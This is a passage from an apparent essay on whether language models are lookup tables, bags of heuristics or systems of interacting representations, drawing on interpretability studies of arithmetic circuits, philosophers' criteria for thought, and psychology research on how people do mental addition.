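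"Robust" behaviour doesn't break down when conditions change slightly. For information, Yetman uses a standard measure:

I(z, R) = H(z) − H(z | R)

H(z) is the uncertainty about z, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. If z is a number's last digit and all ten digits are equally likely, H(z) is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If the state R shows only whether the number is even, five digits remain possible, and H(z | R) is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. R therefore carries one bit of information about the digit.

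Carrying information would be too weak a test on its own, because almost everything carries some information about something else. The map also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but that information doesn't help anyone find their way.

Yetman's argument against the lookup table view is that tables are unproductive, meaning they return only what is already in them. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give the product of 13 × 12. If a model can answer questions unlike any in its training data, it must be doing something other than table lookup. One of his examples is Othello-GPT, which played legal moves even when a quarter of the game tree was left out of its training data.

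Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples from one part of the colour spectrum, each pairing a colour's name with its code, three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. The model then had to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three choices 34 per cent of the time. When they rotated the whole colour space, so that each code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same, the model scored 36 per cent. When they shuffled the names at random, which destroyed those relations, it scored 13 per cent. The rotated pairs are unlikely to have been in the training text, so the model must have used the relations.

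The argument from unfamiliar inputs works only against a table with gaps. Block's machine has a reply to everything the judge could type, so no input is unfamiliar to it, and a full table of 501,501 sums would cover every problem in its range. A network can fill a table only from its training data, so withholding examples from training is a good test for Othello. Short sums are common on the web, so it is much harder to be sure that one was not in the training data.

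### Fuzzy tables

A more flexible kind of table might avoid this objection. A program with a hash table uses each key to calculate where to store the matching value, so it can find the value again without searching. A *fuzzy* hash table puts similar keys in the same "bucket", so it can return a value for a key that was never stored. Walid Saba has compared language models to such tables, and Yetman treats Kambhampati's approximate retrieval as the same idea.

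Yetman's example is a system that translates English words into French by comparing pairs of letters. It has stored "cat" with *chat* and "kitten" with *chaton*. The new word "kitty" contains ki, it, tt and ty. Three of these also occur in "kitten" and none in "cat", so the system answers *chaton*, which is reasonable. Yetman replies that the buckets are themselves learned representations of input features. A fuzzy table is therefore one way a system could use representations, not an alternative to them.

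This counters the claim that retrieval rules out representation, but leaves open whether the system is a kind of lookup table. A fuzzy table can also give the wrong output for an input that resembles one of its entries. "Kitchen" shares ki, it and en with "kitten", so the same system would translate it as *chaton* too.

Relying on the most similar stored example works especially poorly in arithmetic. If a table contains 36 + 58 = 94 and the new problem is 36 + 59, the nearest entry gives 94, which is wrong. A bag of heuristics avoids this by grouping the problem with different neighbours for different parts of the calculation. For the last digit, it groups 36 + 59 with 16 + 29 and 86 + 79. For the size of the answer, it groups 36 + 59 with 35 + 60 and 40 + 55. Each grouping resembles a fuzzy lookup, but both are needed to get 95.

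In 2023, the writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG is a compressed image that loses some detail, and Chiang thought that compression could explain why the model's text seems new. Yetman replies that compression may be how models form representations in the first place. For example, the shortest description of all 501,501 entries in the table of sums is a rule for adding. A system that compressed the table that far would have to calculate each answer when it was needed.

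### Heuristics as a third possibility

Yetman argues partly by elimination. He rejects the lookup table, then says that representation has no other serious rival. But later in the same paper he discusses heuristics, which look like another serious rival.

He imagines a woman called Maha who is driving home when her partner asks her to collect their children from school. She has never driven to the school from where she is, but she arrives home with the children. She may have used a map, on paper or in her head. She may instead have tried every road, or taken every right turn, if that happens to lead to the school from anywhere nearby. She could even turn right out of habit, and so conform to the rule without representing it. Her success therefore doesn't prove that she has a map. She could also have a perfect map and still fail because of roadworks.

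Tom McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that the language model BERT often treated a sentence as implying any other sentence made from its words. By that rule, "The dog chased the cat" implies "The cat chased the dog". The rule worked on common tests but failed on one where shared words didn't indicate whether one sentence implied the other.

Yetman thinks it is too quick to say that such a heuristic isn't robust and so fails the behaviour condition, because robustness depends on the range of conditions one has in mind. BERT's rule about shared words may be part of a representational explanation of how it does well on the common tests, but the rule's failures matter much more when the question is whether BERT understands language.

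The arithmetic heuristics do better by this standard than BERT's rule, because a correct rule about last digits has no exceptions. The neuron for subtractions with answers from 150 to 180 carries information about the answer and raises the logits of suitable answers. Switching off the neurons that match a problem's rules makes the model much more likely to get that problem wrong. Such neurons plausibly meet all four conditions for numbers up to 300, the range that Nikankin and colleagues tested. The neuron would represent that the answer lies in a certain range, but like Maha, it can conform to a rule without representing the rule.

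Yetman accepts that language models sometimes retrieve stored answers and argues only that they don't always do so. He recommends using probes and interventions to find out what a model does in a particular case.

### One entry, many uses

Interventions have shown that a model can contain real table entries without being a lookup table. The feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is such an entry, because it stores that the result ends in 5. It works with the numbers in either order, so a complete set would need only 55 entries. Its key is also very abstract, as Lindsey and colleagues found the feature active in many texts that don't look like arithmetic, including the journal citation described earlier.

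One was a table of astronomical measurements, with a start and an end time for each. Earlier measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the latest began at minute 6, so the model predicted that this one would end at minute 45. Another was a table in which the cost rose by about 9,000, from 26,880 to 35,820.

A list of questions and answers could not work like this, because the text doesn't contain the whole lookup key. The astronomical table gives the start and end times but not the length of 39 minutes, which the model has to compute from the earlier rows. The year 1959 doesn't appear in the citation either. The model must also detect that the situation calls for addition, and Lindsey and colleagues don't yet know how it does this.

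The entry outputs a digit rather than the final answer, and other parts of the network turn that digit into a year. Suppressing the feature in the citation had a weak direct effect on the predicted year, but the indirect effect, through later features that represent the sum, was strong enough to change the prediction.

### Tables of circuits and bags of lookups

One could keep the idea of a table by changing what it stores. On this view, a language model is a giant table of shallow circuits, each of which does a small calculation. A forward pass selects the relevant circuits, and one circuit can use another's output. The model's range of abilities comes from the enormous number of circuits and the ways they combine, so no single circuit has to be sophisticated.

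*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defines a heuristic as a simple, local function that a network learns from its training data, and includes lookups in the definition. One heuristic might retrieve "Paris" as the location of the Eiffel Tower, while another might strengthen the representation of a dog when ears and a snout are present. On this view, a network generalises by combining its heuristics in new ways, and even search or planning could be built from them. The essay's guess is that a single forward pass might involve between a thousand and a million heuristics.

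Although one position describes a table of small calculations and the other a bag of small lookups, both allow composed computation, in which the output of one part becomes the input of another. The order of the parts then matters, so neither position describes a lookup table in Block's sense or a bag whose contributions are just added together.

They also share a weakness, which the essay acknowledges in its own case. Any computation can be broken into simple functions if the bag is large enough, so the general claim fits every possible result. The essay's claim that people will be able to understand the pieces is more testable. Nikankin and colleagues could label 91 per cent of arithmetic neurons, which offers some support for it. But the essay also says that simple heuristics are easier to find than complicated structures, so researchers will tend to find more of them even if both are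 common.

### Looking up an answer and looking up a part

Where the lookup occurs in the computation matters most. A table of sums returns its entry for "36 + 59" as the answer, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku looks up a last digit and still has to combine it with an estimate of the sum's size.

Llama3-8B's direct heuristics are closer to a lookup table than this, because their values can go straight to the output. But each heuristic retrieves a set of candidate answers, such as the numbers from 150 to 180, and the model still has to add up the support for each candidate. It can therefore answer "226 − 68" correctly without having stored 158 as the answer to that problem.

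## Do the heuristics count as interacting internal states?

A bag of heuristics can differ from a lookup table and still, like Block's machine, lack internal states that affect one another. On the functionalist view, a thinking system must have such states, but a network could add up thousands of votes for an answer without any vote affecting another. Whether the heuristics meet this requirement depends on what counts as interaction between two states.

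### Four grades of interaction

The arrangements that researchers have found fall into four grades, from the least interaction to the most:

| Grade | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Summed votes | Several units each change an answer's logit, and the changes add up | The patches of an image in BagNet; probably many direct heuristics in Llama3-8B |
| Conjunction | One unit fires only when several conditions hold together | The neuron for answers from 150 to 180; the "6 and 9" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
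| Relay | One unit's output changes what a later unit does | Neuron 421 in Othello-GPT, which one earlier neuron helps to fire and another can block |
| Shared result | Several later processes use the same partial result | The board in Othello-GPT; the computed 14 in Llama-3.1-8B |

The same neuron can belong to more than one grade. The neuron for 150 to 180 is a conjunction in relation to the two numbers in "226 − 68", because neither number alone is enough to make it fire, but it is a vote in relation to a neuron that promotes answers ending in 8. A network can therefore combine its representations of the two numbers even if its heuristics don't affect one another.

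A conjunction can't be enough for thinking, though, if the criterion is to exclude Block's machine. A lookup table's entry for 36 + 27 responds only when both numbers match, so it is a stricter conjunction than any heuristic. The heuristic covers more inputs, but its parts don't interact any more than the entry's do. The criterion must therefore require at least a relay, in which one internal state changes another.

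A shared result is a better candidate for an interacting internal state than a relay between two neurons, because it is available for different purposes, while a relay may have only one use. The belief that it is raining can lead you to take an umbrella, close a window or call off a match, depending on what else you believe and want. The computed 14 is a little like this. Llama-3.1-8B normally turns it into a month, but outputs it as a number when researchers move it into an addition problem.

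### Removing two parts at once

Removing one component shows whether it matters, but not whether it interacts with another. To find that out, researchers can remove two components, i and j, separately and then together. If L is the logit of the right answer, they compute

D = L(both present) − L(without i) − L(without j) + L(without both)

The first two logits give the effect of i when j is present, and the other two give the effect of i when j is absent. D is the difference between these effects. If the components are pure votes, i adds the same amount either way, so D is zero.

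Suppose the right answer has a logit of 5, of which i and j contribute 1.5 each. Removing either leaves 3.5 and removing both leaves 2, so D = 5 − 3.5 − 3.5 + 2 = 0. Suppose also that a rival answer has a logit of 3 throughout. The model still answers correctly if one component is removed (3.5 to 3), but not if both are (2 to 3). Applied to accuracy, the same formula gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which suggests an interaction even though the two components' contributions to the logit only add.

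Probabilities are misleading too, because the conversion from logits to probabilities isn't linear. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of the right answer is 0.88 with both components, 0.62 with either one alone and 0.27 with neither. The formula then gives about −0.1.

If the components do interact, the sign of D gives a clue to how:

| Relationship | Both | Without i | Without j | Without both | D |
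|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Each needs the other | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Each can replace the other | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | −3 |

Brendel and Bethge's test for image networks follows the same logic, but they hid parts of the picture and left the network intact. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) works out the general theory for components of a transformer. It defines the interaction between two components with the opposite sign, and shows that the effect of removing a larger group is the sum of the individual effects plus a term for every pair, every trio and so on. Ten components have 1,013 such terms, so testing every pair can still miss an interaction among three components.

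### What the test finds in a well-studied circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified 26 attention heads that matter for this task and sorted them by role. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others use this to turn attention away from the repeated name, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. The same researchers also found backup heads, but only by removing the name movers as a group.

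The measure was the right name's lead over the wrong one, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts. With the sign convention used above, D was positive for all 36 pairs of heads that combined one from the detecting stage with one from the stage that uses its information, ranging from 0.004 to 0.503. One would expect this of relays, since a head that uses information is less useful when the head that supplies it is gone.

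One backup head had an effect of 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 without the name movers, so its D with that group was −0.26. Three other heads that researchers had also classed as backups had almost the same effect with or without the name movers, so they behave as votes in relation to that group.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found a larger discrepancy in the same model and task. Removing 11 name movers and backups together reduced the right name's lead by 1.30, while their separate effects added up to only 0.67. For a random set of 11 heads, the joint effect was roughly the sum of the separate ones. Interactions may therefore be concentrated among components with related functions, which would make it unsafe to infer from a random sample that a whole mechanism is additive.

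A component's contribution can even change sign when other components are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the heads outside the 26-head circuit add 1.44 to the lead when the circuit is intact but subtract 1.08 when it is missing. Removing all 144 heads in the model therefore does less damage than removing only those 26.

### Complications

In a real transformer, D isn't exactly zero for pure votes, because the network rescales the residual stream by its overall size before computing the logits. One neuron's contribution can therefore weaken another's by making the stream larger. Suppose everything else in the stream has size 4, at right angles to the direction that favours the correct answer, and two neurons each add 1.5 in that direction. With both neurons, the stream's length is √(4² + 3²) = 5, and the rescaled support for the answer is 3/5, or 0.60. With one neuron it is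 1.5/√(4² + 1.5²), or 0.35, and with neither it is 0. D is then 0.60 − 0.35 − 0.35 + 0 = −0.10, as if the neurons were partly backups. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the rescaling factor at its value in the intact run.

The other complication is that neurons in later layers take input from earlier ones. The test has to let the later neurons respond, because if researchers held them at their original activity, the contributions would just add up in the stream and the result would always be zero. When the later neurons can respond, a nonzero result shows that something depends on both components, but doesn't identify it. Two neurons in the same layer can't receive each other's output, so a later unit must be taking input from both. If the neurons are in different layers, one may be feeding the other, which researchers can check with path patching.

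The result also depends on which parts are compared. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 small transformers that researchers had compiled from written programs, so their steps were known. In 99 of them, no component interacted with the routes that bypass it. These networks can still have steps. If one step only passes its result to the next, and nothing else affects how the next step uses it, the first step has nothing on the bypass to interact with. Comparing the two steps with each other would give a positive D, since neither is useful alone.

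The result also depends on what replaces the removed activity. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared setting components to zero with patching in activity from another input. In all five cases, the effects of the two methods clearly differed, by between 0.224 and 0.852 on the paper's scale. A replacement that is very similar to the original activity can hide an interaction, because a smaller change tends to produce a smaller interaction. Patching activity from "226 − 67" into "226 − 68" would therefore be a weaker test than patching in activity from "21 + 17".

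### Has anyone tested the arithmetic heuristics?

No published study appears to have run this test on arithmetic heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues, who describe the heuristics as independent, removed whole types of them as well as groups chosen to match a problem. But they measured the damage in accuracy, and they didn't compare the effect of removing two groups together with the sum of the separate effects. The model kept about two thirds of its answers after losing one type and far fewer after losing several, which is consistent both with pure votes and with heuristics that take over from one another.

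The closest experiment on individual neurons is in *Perturbation Probing* (2026), which examined neurons that affect the behaviour of chat models rather than neurons that do arithmetic. It measured interactions between neurons in different layers, covering 184 pairs among the 30 most important neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 pairs among the top 20 in a Qwen model. The strongest interactions were between neurons in adjacent or nearly adjacent late layers. Across 16 prompts, however, they didn't add up to a consistent correction, and the paper treats the neurons' effects as additive to a first approximation. If the same were true of arithmetic neurons, "bag" would be a fair but inexact description.

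The task closest to arithmetic, however, gives evidence of interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested models that complete a range of years, where the second year has to be later than the first. They ranked attention heads by how much removing each head's normal activity hurt performance, and again by how much restoring it in a corrupted run helped. If the heads didn't interact, the two rankings would be identical. Their correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and only 0.10 in GPT-2 XL, the largest version. This result may not apply to arithmetic in Llama3-8B, where most of the important later components are MLP neurons rather than attention heads.

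Testing every pair of the 3,200 addition neurons in Llama3-8B would take about 5.1 million comparisons for each problem. Researchers could instead group the neurons by type. They could remove the range heuristics alone, the digit-pattern heuristics alone, and then both together, measuring how far 158 leads 168 each time. They needn't test heuristics in the final layer, which write straight to the output and so must have a D of zero once the rescaling is fixed. In earlier layers, a D near zero would support the bag of heuristics, while a large positive D would mean that the heuristics depend on one another.

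Some interaction is likely, because an indirect heuristic can help only if a later layer uses its output. It is unknown how much of the model's arithmetic depends on this interaction.

### Are summed votes already a joint cause?

One could object that votes do interact, because whether one vote changes the answer depends on the others. In the example with logits of 5 and 3, removing i changes the answer only if j is already missing. Neither vote is responsible by itself, so the two seem to cause the outcome together.

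The heuristics' votes combine to determine the answer, but the functionalist criterion describes states that affect one another. Millière and Buckner use the philosopher James Woodward's definition, on which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, while everything else stays fixed. By this definition, each vote is a cause of the answer's logit, but the votes aren't causes of one another, because changing one leaves the others as they were. A threshold at the end isn't enough to make them interact. Two weights may tip a scale only when both are in the pan, but neither weight acts on the other.

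Every transformer adds up contributions, so this alone doesn't make a network a mere bag of heuristics. Millière and Buckner warn against treating a description of a network's mathematics as an explanation of what it does, and "it only adds up votes" can be such a description. In Llama-3.1-8B's calendar calculations, the sum of 28 neurons' contributions is an intermediate state because later layers use it.

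Something similar can happen when a model writes a longer text. Once the heuristics' votes have selected 158, the model can halve it or compare it with another number in later passes. The votes still don't affect one another within a pass, but together they produce a state that affects later passes. Whether a bag of heuristics meets the criterion can therefore depend on whether one considers a single pass or all the passes that produce an answer.

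### How much interaction do philosophers require?

Philosophers who write about language models rarely specify a grade of interaction, but their arguments imply one.

Millière and Buckner seem to require the least. In the first part of their introduction, they argue that language models are more than Blockheads because the models can blend patterns from their training data into new outputs. They cite an empiricist tradition, including Hume, which holds that sufficiently flexible copying of abstract patterns could be the basis of intelligence and even rational decision-making. Adding up the contributions of many heuristics is one way to blend patterns, so their argument doesn't obviously require a relay.

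A network represents something only if it uses the information it contains. If you throw block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't mean the pond represents the word. Similarly, a probe might recover a number's last digit from a network's activity even if the network doesn't use that digit. The direct heuristics meet this requirement even if they only vote on the answer, because removing them changes it.

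Beckmann and Queloz offer a more detailed scheme. They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts or aspects connect, and they distinguish three levels:

- *Conceptual understanding* is having a feature that unifies the many ways in which one thing can appear. Researchers at Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responded to descriptions in several languages and to pictures. When they set it to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.
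- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects features into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and can keep track of changes, as Othello-GPT does with the board.
- *Principled understanding* replaces a collection of separate facts with a compact mechanism that generates them. The small network that learned modular addition is their main example.

The first level requires a relay, because a feature has to influence later processing to count. The second requires a shared result, at least in Othello-GPT, where many neurons use the same board. The third does not require the most interaction. The small network combines its representations of the two numbers in a conjunction, then adds up votes from five circles. Beckmann and Queloz rank this level highest because one principle covers all the cases. Their scale measures how much a mechanism unifies, and a system could score well on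 it with little interaction.

They also cite the five circles as a small example of what they call a "motley mix", in which many mechanisms of varying quality run in parallel. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, one route favours sports in general, and another starts from his name and favours basketball. They compare a language model to a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise, "working largely in isolation with only occasional collaboration".

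Beckmann and Queloz draw their evidence for differences in quality partly from Merullo and colleagues, who separated the weights that many inputs rely on from those that matter only in specific cases. Removing the specialised weights suppressed word-for-word recitation and answers from memory, but largely spared logical reasoning and answers based on a supplied text. This supports the idea of a mixture but doesn't show how isolated its parts are, and on that point Beckmann and Queloz rely on individual examples. The results from GPT-2 suggest that the parts of a single circuit can collaborate more than occasionally.

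Beckmann and Queloz conclude that language models can have real understanding but that it deserves limited trust. Even when a model contains a sound mechanism, shallower ones may determine its answer. They mention a circuit that handles the logical form of simple arguments correctly but is overridden by other mechanisms when the premises are implausible. In that case, more interaction between the mechanisms might help, for example if one could suppress the others when they conflict with it. Beckmann and Queloz object to the lack of any overall control, not to heuristics as such.

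### Does the interaction have to respect what the states represent?

Two states can affect each other for reasons that have nothing to do with what they represent. In the rescaling example, one neuron weakens another's contribution only because it makes the stream larger, and it would do so whatever the two neurons represented. Several philosophers therefore care less about how much states interact than about whether the interaction makes sense given what the states represent.

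*Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) illustrates the point with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Investigators varied the crowd, the handler and what Hans could see, and found that his success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans was responding to people's unintended cues. Grzankowski says that to do arithmetic, Hans would have needed to comprehend the numbers and act on that basis.

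Grzankowski criticizes a study by Bubeck and colleagues, who credited GPT-4 with "sparks" of general intelligence because of its answers to difficult questions. He argues that we can learn something from similar tests on a child or a crow because we have independent evidence that their brains resemble those of adult humans. We have no such evidence for a language model, so researchers have to look inside it. He thinks that older AI systems lacked flexibility and "semantic sensitivity", and that language models are making progress on both.

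His argument doesn't imply a particular grade of interaction, but by his standard the arithmetic heuristics do better than Hans, because they respond to the sizes, remainders and digits of the numbers in the problem, which do determine the answer. A heuristic could respond to these properties without affecting any other heuristic.

Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) comes closer to requiring a relay. It considers five conditions on mental representation. Two of them, taken from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, are that a representation has to be causally effective and that it has to affect behaviour in ways that match ordinary reasoning. For arithmetic, they say, a model would need a series of representations that change in lawful ways. A single round of voting has no such series. They think language models meet all five conditions, but leave open whether the models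 have beliefs and desires, which would also require stable dispositions to act.

Their main evidence from arithmetic is the small network that adds numbers by placing them on circles. This network may not be typical of language models, and it's debatable whether multiplying sines and cosines matches ordinary reasoning. The method resembles counting round a clock face, but not the way most people add 36 and 27. If getting the same results were enough to meet Fodor's condition, the condition would add little to a test of behaviour.

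Goldstein and Levinstein also argue that models generalise too well to be merely memorising text and extending it with shallow heuristics, again citing the small network, along with Othello-GPT. This is a good argument against memorisation but a weaker one against heuristics, because a bag of heuristics can also generalise to new sums. To show that a model has more than heuristics, they would need evidence about its mechanism as well as its success with new problems.

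Stoljar and Zhang (2024) take the most demanding view, in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*. They argue that thinkers are by nature rational, and that if ChatGPT had thoughts it would not be rational, because it would not respond correctly to its evidence. They conclude that ChatGPT doesn't think. On their account, a rational being mostly makes correct inferences, in which the beliefs it starts from entail or support the belief it ends with. Such inferences require one state to lead to another, and so at least a relay, but no amount of interaction would be enough by itself. They object that the model's beliefs would be about statistical patterns in words and not about the world.

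Arithmetic is an awkward case for this argument. The neuron for 150 to 180 groups tokens by the size of the numbers they stand for, which the tokens' arbitrary codes don't indicate. The model learned this grouping from text, but it is a fact about numbers as much as about words. Stoljar and Zhang could reply that the neuron only makes certain tokens more likely, and that correct inferences about tokens don't by themselves amount to inferences about anything else.

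Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reject the claim that thinkers must be rational. Being irrational means making bad inferences, but a pupil who makes bad inferences in a maths test is still reasoning, so an irrational model would still be thinking. They suggest that language models, if they think at all, may only associate. In association, one thought prompts another without being a reason for it, so the process is neither rational nor irrational. They argue that we can change how a model moves from one state to another only in ways that change associations.

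On this view, a relay isn't enough for inference, because an association is a relay too. Theories differ on what else an inference needs, and Gottlieb and colleagues discuss three. Paul Boghossian holds that the thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion. It is hard to see what in a bag of heuristics could do this. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum require a built-in rule that applies to thoughts because of their structure, whatever they are about. The addition circuit in the "Assign and Add" network is somewhat like such a rule, since it adds any two values it receives, whether written as numbers or as variables. But a number's position on a circle doesn't have parts in the way a sentence does, so it may not be the right kind of structure.

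Cameron Buckner's theory is the most favourable to heuristics. He treats inference as a refined form of association, based on judgements of similarity. His example is a group of lions that don't usually hunt giraffes but have learned that they can safely hunt one that is stuck in a sandy riverbed. A lioness therefore has to respond to the combination of giraffe and riverbed, rather than to the giraffe alone. A neuron that responds to 226 only in combination with certain second numbers does something similar, though the lioness's judgement also leads to an action that suits what she wants.

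Removing components shows only that one state depends on another. Swapping the states' contents is a better test of whether their interaction fits what they represent. When Feucht and colleagues swapped the starting month in a calendar question, the answer usually changed to the month that the new start implied, so the later processing correctly used the starting month it received.

Votes can pass a similar test without interacting. For example, one heuristic might represent the answer as lying between 150 and 180, another as ending in 8, and a third as leaving a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Together their votes favour 158, the only number that fits all three conditions. If researchers changed the remainder to 0, the votes would favour 168, the only number that would then fit. So the network can reach the same conclusion as a valid inference even though none of the three states has affected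 the others.

The difference appears when the heuristics conflict. Suppose one of them misfires, so that the network represents the answer as lying between 150 and 180, ending in 8 and being odd. No number fits all three descriptions, and a person who believed them would have reason to give one up. A sum of votes favours whichever candidates have the most support. To detect the contradiction, the network would need a later unit that takes input from both the last-digit and odd-number heuristics. To correct it, that unit would have to change the computation that follows.

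## Does human arithmetic pass the same test?

Philosophers take most of these standards from human reasoning, but people may not always meet them. An adult who sees "3 + 4" answers in about a second and usually can't describe any steps. If the adult just recalled the 7 from memory, they did much the same thing as Block's machine on that problem. Psychologists have timed such answers for more than fifty years to find out where they come from.

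### From counting to remembering

*Materials count*, a study of how young children learn to add, lists four main strategies. For 4 + 3, a child may count out 4, count out 3 and then count all 7, or may start from 4 and count "5, 6, 7". A child can also break a problem into easier ones, for instance by turning 4 + 7 into 4 + 6 + 1. The last strategy is retrieval, which means remembering the answer.

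In 1984, Robert Siegler and Jeff Shrager proposed a model of how children choose between retrieval and other strategies. *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving* (Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet, 2016) summarises the model as follows. Memory links each problem to several possible answers, including wrong ones. Each time a child gives an answer, its link to the problem gets stronger, however the child reached it. A child who sees a problem tries to remember an answer and gives it only if its link is stronger than a confidence threshold. After a limited number of failed attempts, the child falls back on another strategy, such as counting.

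Suppose the link from 4 + 1 to 5 has 80 per cent of the total strength for that problem, while the link from 4 + 5 to 9 has only 35 per cent, because 8 and 10 are also strong. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the child remembers the first answer and counts to get the second. Counting then strengthens the link to 9, so the child may eventually remember that answer too. When Siegler and Shrager simulated this process, retrieval became more common, especially for the smallest sums, which young children meet most often and solve most accurately.

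Adults still take longer to add larger numbers, which psychologists call the problem-size effect. In 1972, Guy Groen and John Parkman found that first-graders took about 410 milliseconds longer for each increase of one in the smaller number, as one would expect if they were counting up from the larger number. For adults the figure was 20 milliseconds, which seemed too fast for counting. Groen and Parkman suggested that adults usually retrieve the answer from memory but count about 5 per cent of the time. Since 5 per cent of 410 is about 20, occasional counting would explain the whole effect.

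Mark Ashcraft and colleagues proposed instead that adults search a mental table of the 100 basic sums, starting from 0 + 0, so larger sums take longer to find. On this account, people have a fairly literal lookup table.

Adults' descriptions of how they do arithmetic suggest more variety. In *Multiple routes to solution of single-digit multiplication problems*, LeFevre, Bisanz and colleagues (1996) asked students how they had solved each problem. The students reported retrieval about 80 per cent of the time. For the rest, they described using rules such as "anything times 0 is 0", adding repeatedly, counting in fives or working from a fact they knew. In a study of addition from the same year, cited by Uittenhove and colleagues, adults reported retrieval for more than 80 per cent of sums up to 10 but for fewer than half of larger sums.

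### Mistakes from neighbouring problems

In *Time Course of Error Priming in Number-Fact Retrieval*, Campbell and Clark (1989) had adults answer multiplication problems as quickly as they could, in blocks of 31 problems, each with a different answer. The adults got between 7.9 and 11.5 per cent wrong, depending on the condition. At least 90 per cent of the wrong answers were correct answers to other problems in the tables. Earlier work had found that such errors usually come from the same times table, such as 24 or 28 for 3 × 7.

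Mistakes also depended on what people had just said. People mistakenly repeated answers from the previous ten problems 35 to 72 per cent more often than chance would predict. Someone who had recently solved 6 × 7, for example, was more likely to say that 6 × 8 is 42. Human memory for number facts therefore involves states that act on one another, unlike a printed table, where looking up one entry doesn't affect the next. But this isn't the kind of interaction that matters for inference, because having just said "42" is no reason to think that 6 × 8 is 42.

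Dallaway (1992), in *Memory for Multiplication Facts*, reproduced many of these mistakes with a small neural network that had ten units between its input and output. It learned all 64 problems from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9 and got every one right when given enough time, but it made mistakes when it had to answer early. On 3 × 8, for instance, 27 was briefly ahead of 24. After full training, 86.5 per cent of the network's mistakes were correct answers to another problem that shared a number with the one presented, compared with 79.1 per cent for 60 adults.

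Some of the network's units responded to small products, others to medium or large ones, and one to the three and four times tables. These are much like the range heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B more than thirty years later. What psychologists call retrieval could therefore be made up of a bag of heuristics. The network is only weak evidence that human memory works this way, because it made mistakes more than twice as often as the adults and its response times had little in common with theirs.

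### Remembering, or counting very fast?

Twenty milliseconds per step is too fast for deliberate counting, but perhaps not for counting that has become automatic. In 2012, Michel Fayol and Catherine Thevenot showed adults the plus sign 150 milliseconds before the two numbers. This made them faster even on sums as easy as 2 + 3. Seeing the minus sign early also sped up subtraction, but seeing the multiplication sign early did not speed up multiplication. Fayol and Thevenot concluded that the plus sign triggers a procedure for adding, whereas people mostly recall products from memory.

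Uittenhove and colleagues tested this idea with 90 students, who solved all 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9 six times. A week later the students solved them once more and said how they had done it. The researchers concentrated on 51 students who reported remembering all the sums of two different numbers up to 4, and nearly all the others with a total of 10 or less. If they had simply remembered the answers, one might expect similar response times throughout, but the smallest sums showed a much larger size effect than the rest:

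| Type of sum | Example | Extra time for each unit of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Two different numbers up to 4 | 3 + 2 | 47 ms |
| A number added to itself | 4 + 4 | 8 ms |
| 1 and a number above 4 | 6 + 1 | 7 ms |
| Other sums up to 10 | 3 + 6 | −5 ms |

Uittenhove and colleagues infer that people solve the smallest sums by moving along a mental number line so quickly that they notice only the result. They think the process stops at 4 because people can hold only about four items in the focus of attention at once.

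Chen and Campbell (2017) defend retrieval in *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition*. They point out that the 51 students added 1 and 4 about 48 milliseconds faster than 2 and 3, although counting to 5 should take the same number of steps in both cases. They also object that the students described their methods only after solving every problem six times. Some may have counted at first and remembered the answers by then, and a few slow counts would be enough to produce the size effect. The predictions of Campbell's own model of retrieval, in which similar facts compete, had a correlation of 0.96 with the response times for the smallest sums.

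Practice provides another test, because practising a procedure should help with new problems that use it. People who practise counting through the alphabet to solve B + 3 = E also get faster at B + 2. In three experiments with 108 people, Chen found that practising ordinary sums such as 4 + 3 made people faster at those sums but not at new ones such as 4 + 2.

In *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) reply that Campbell's model predicts a similar size effect for the other small sums, where the students showed none. They say the difference disappears only because Chen and Campbell leave out sums to 9 and 10.

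Researchers still disagree about whether people solve small sums by automatic counting or by retrieval. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* (2023) found that part of the brain's parietal lobe responds more strongly to the size of very small sums as children get older, which is consistent with counting becoming automatic. But in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, a study of 61 children, Andras and Macizo (2026) argue for retrieval. By sixth grade, the size effect had disappeared for sums of a number with itself, such as 3 + 3. It remained for sums of two different numbers, but without the division between very small and slightly larger sums that the counting theory predicts.

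The counting and memory accounts of addition may both be partly right. *A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026) describes a model in which practice makes counting faster and memory stronger, and the model uses whichever should take less time. It reproduced results from adults who spent three weeks learning to add numbers to letters. They memorised the larger problems first, probably because those took longest to count. By the end, neither strategy had completely replaced the other.

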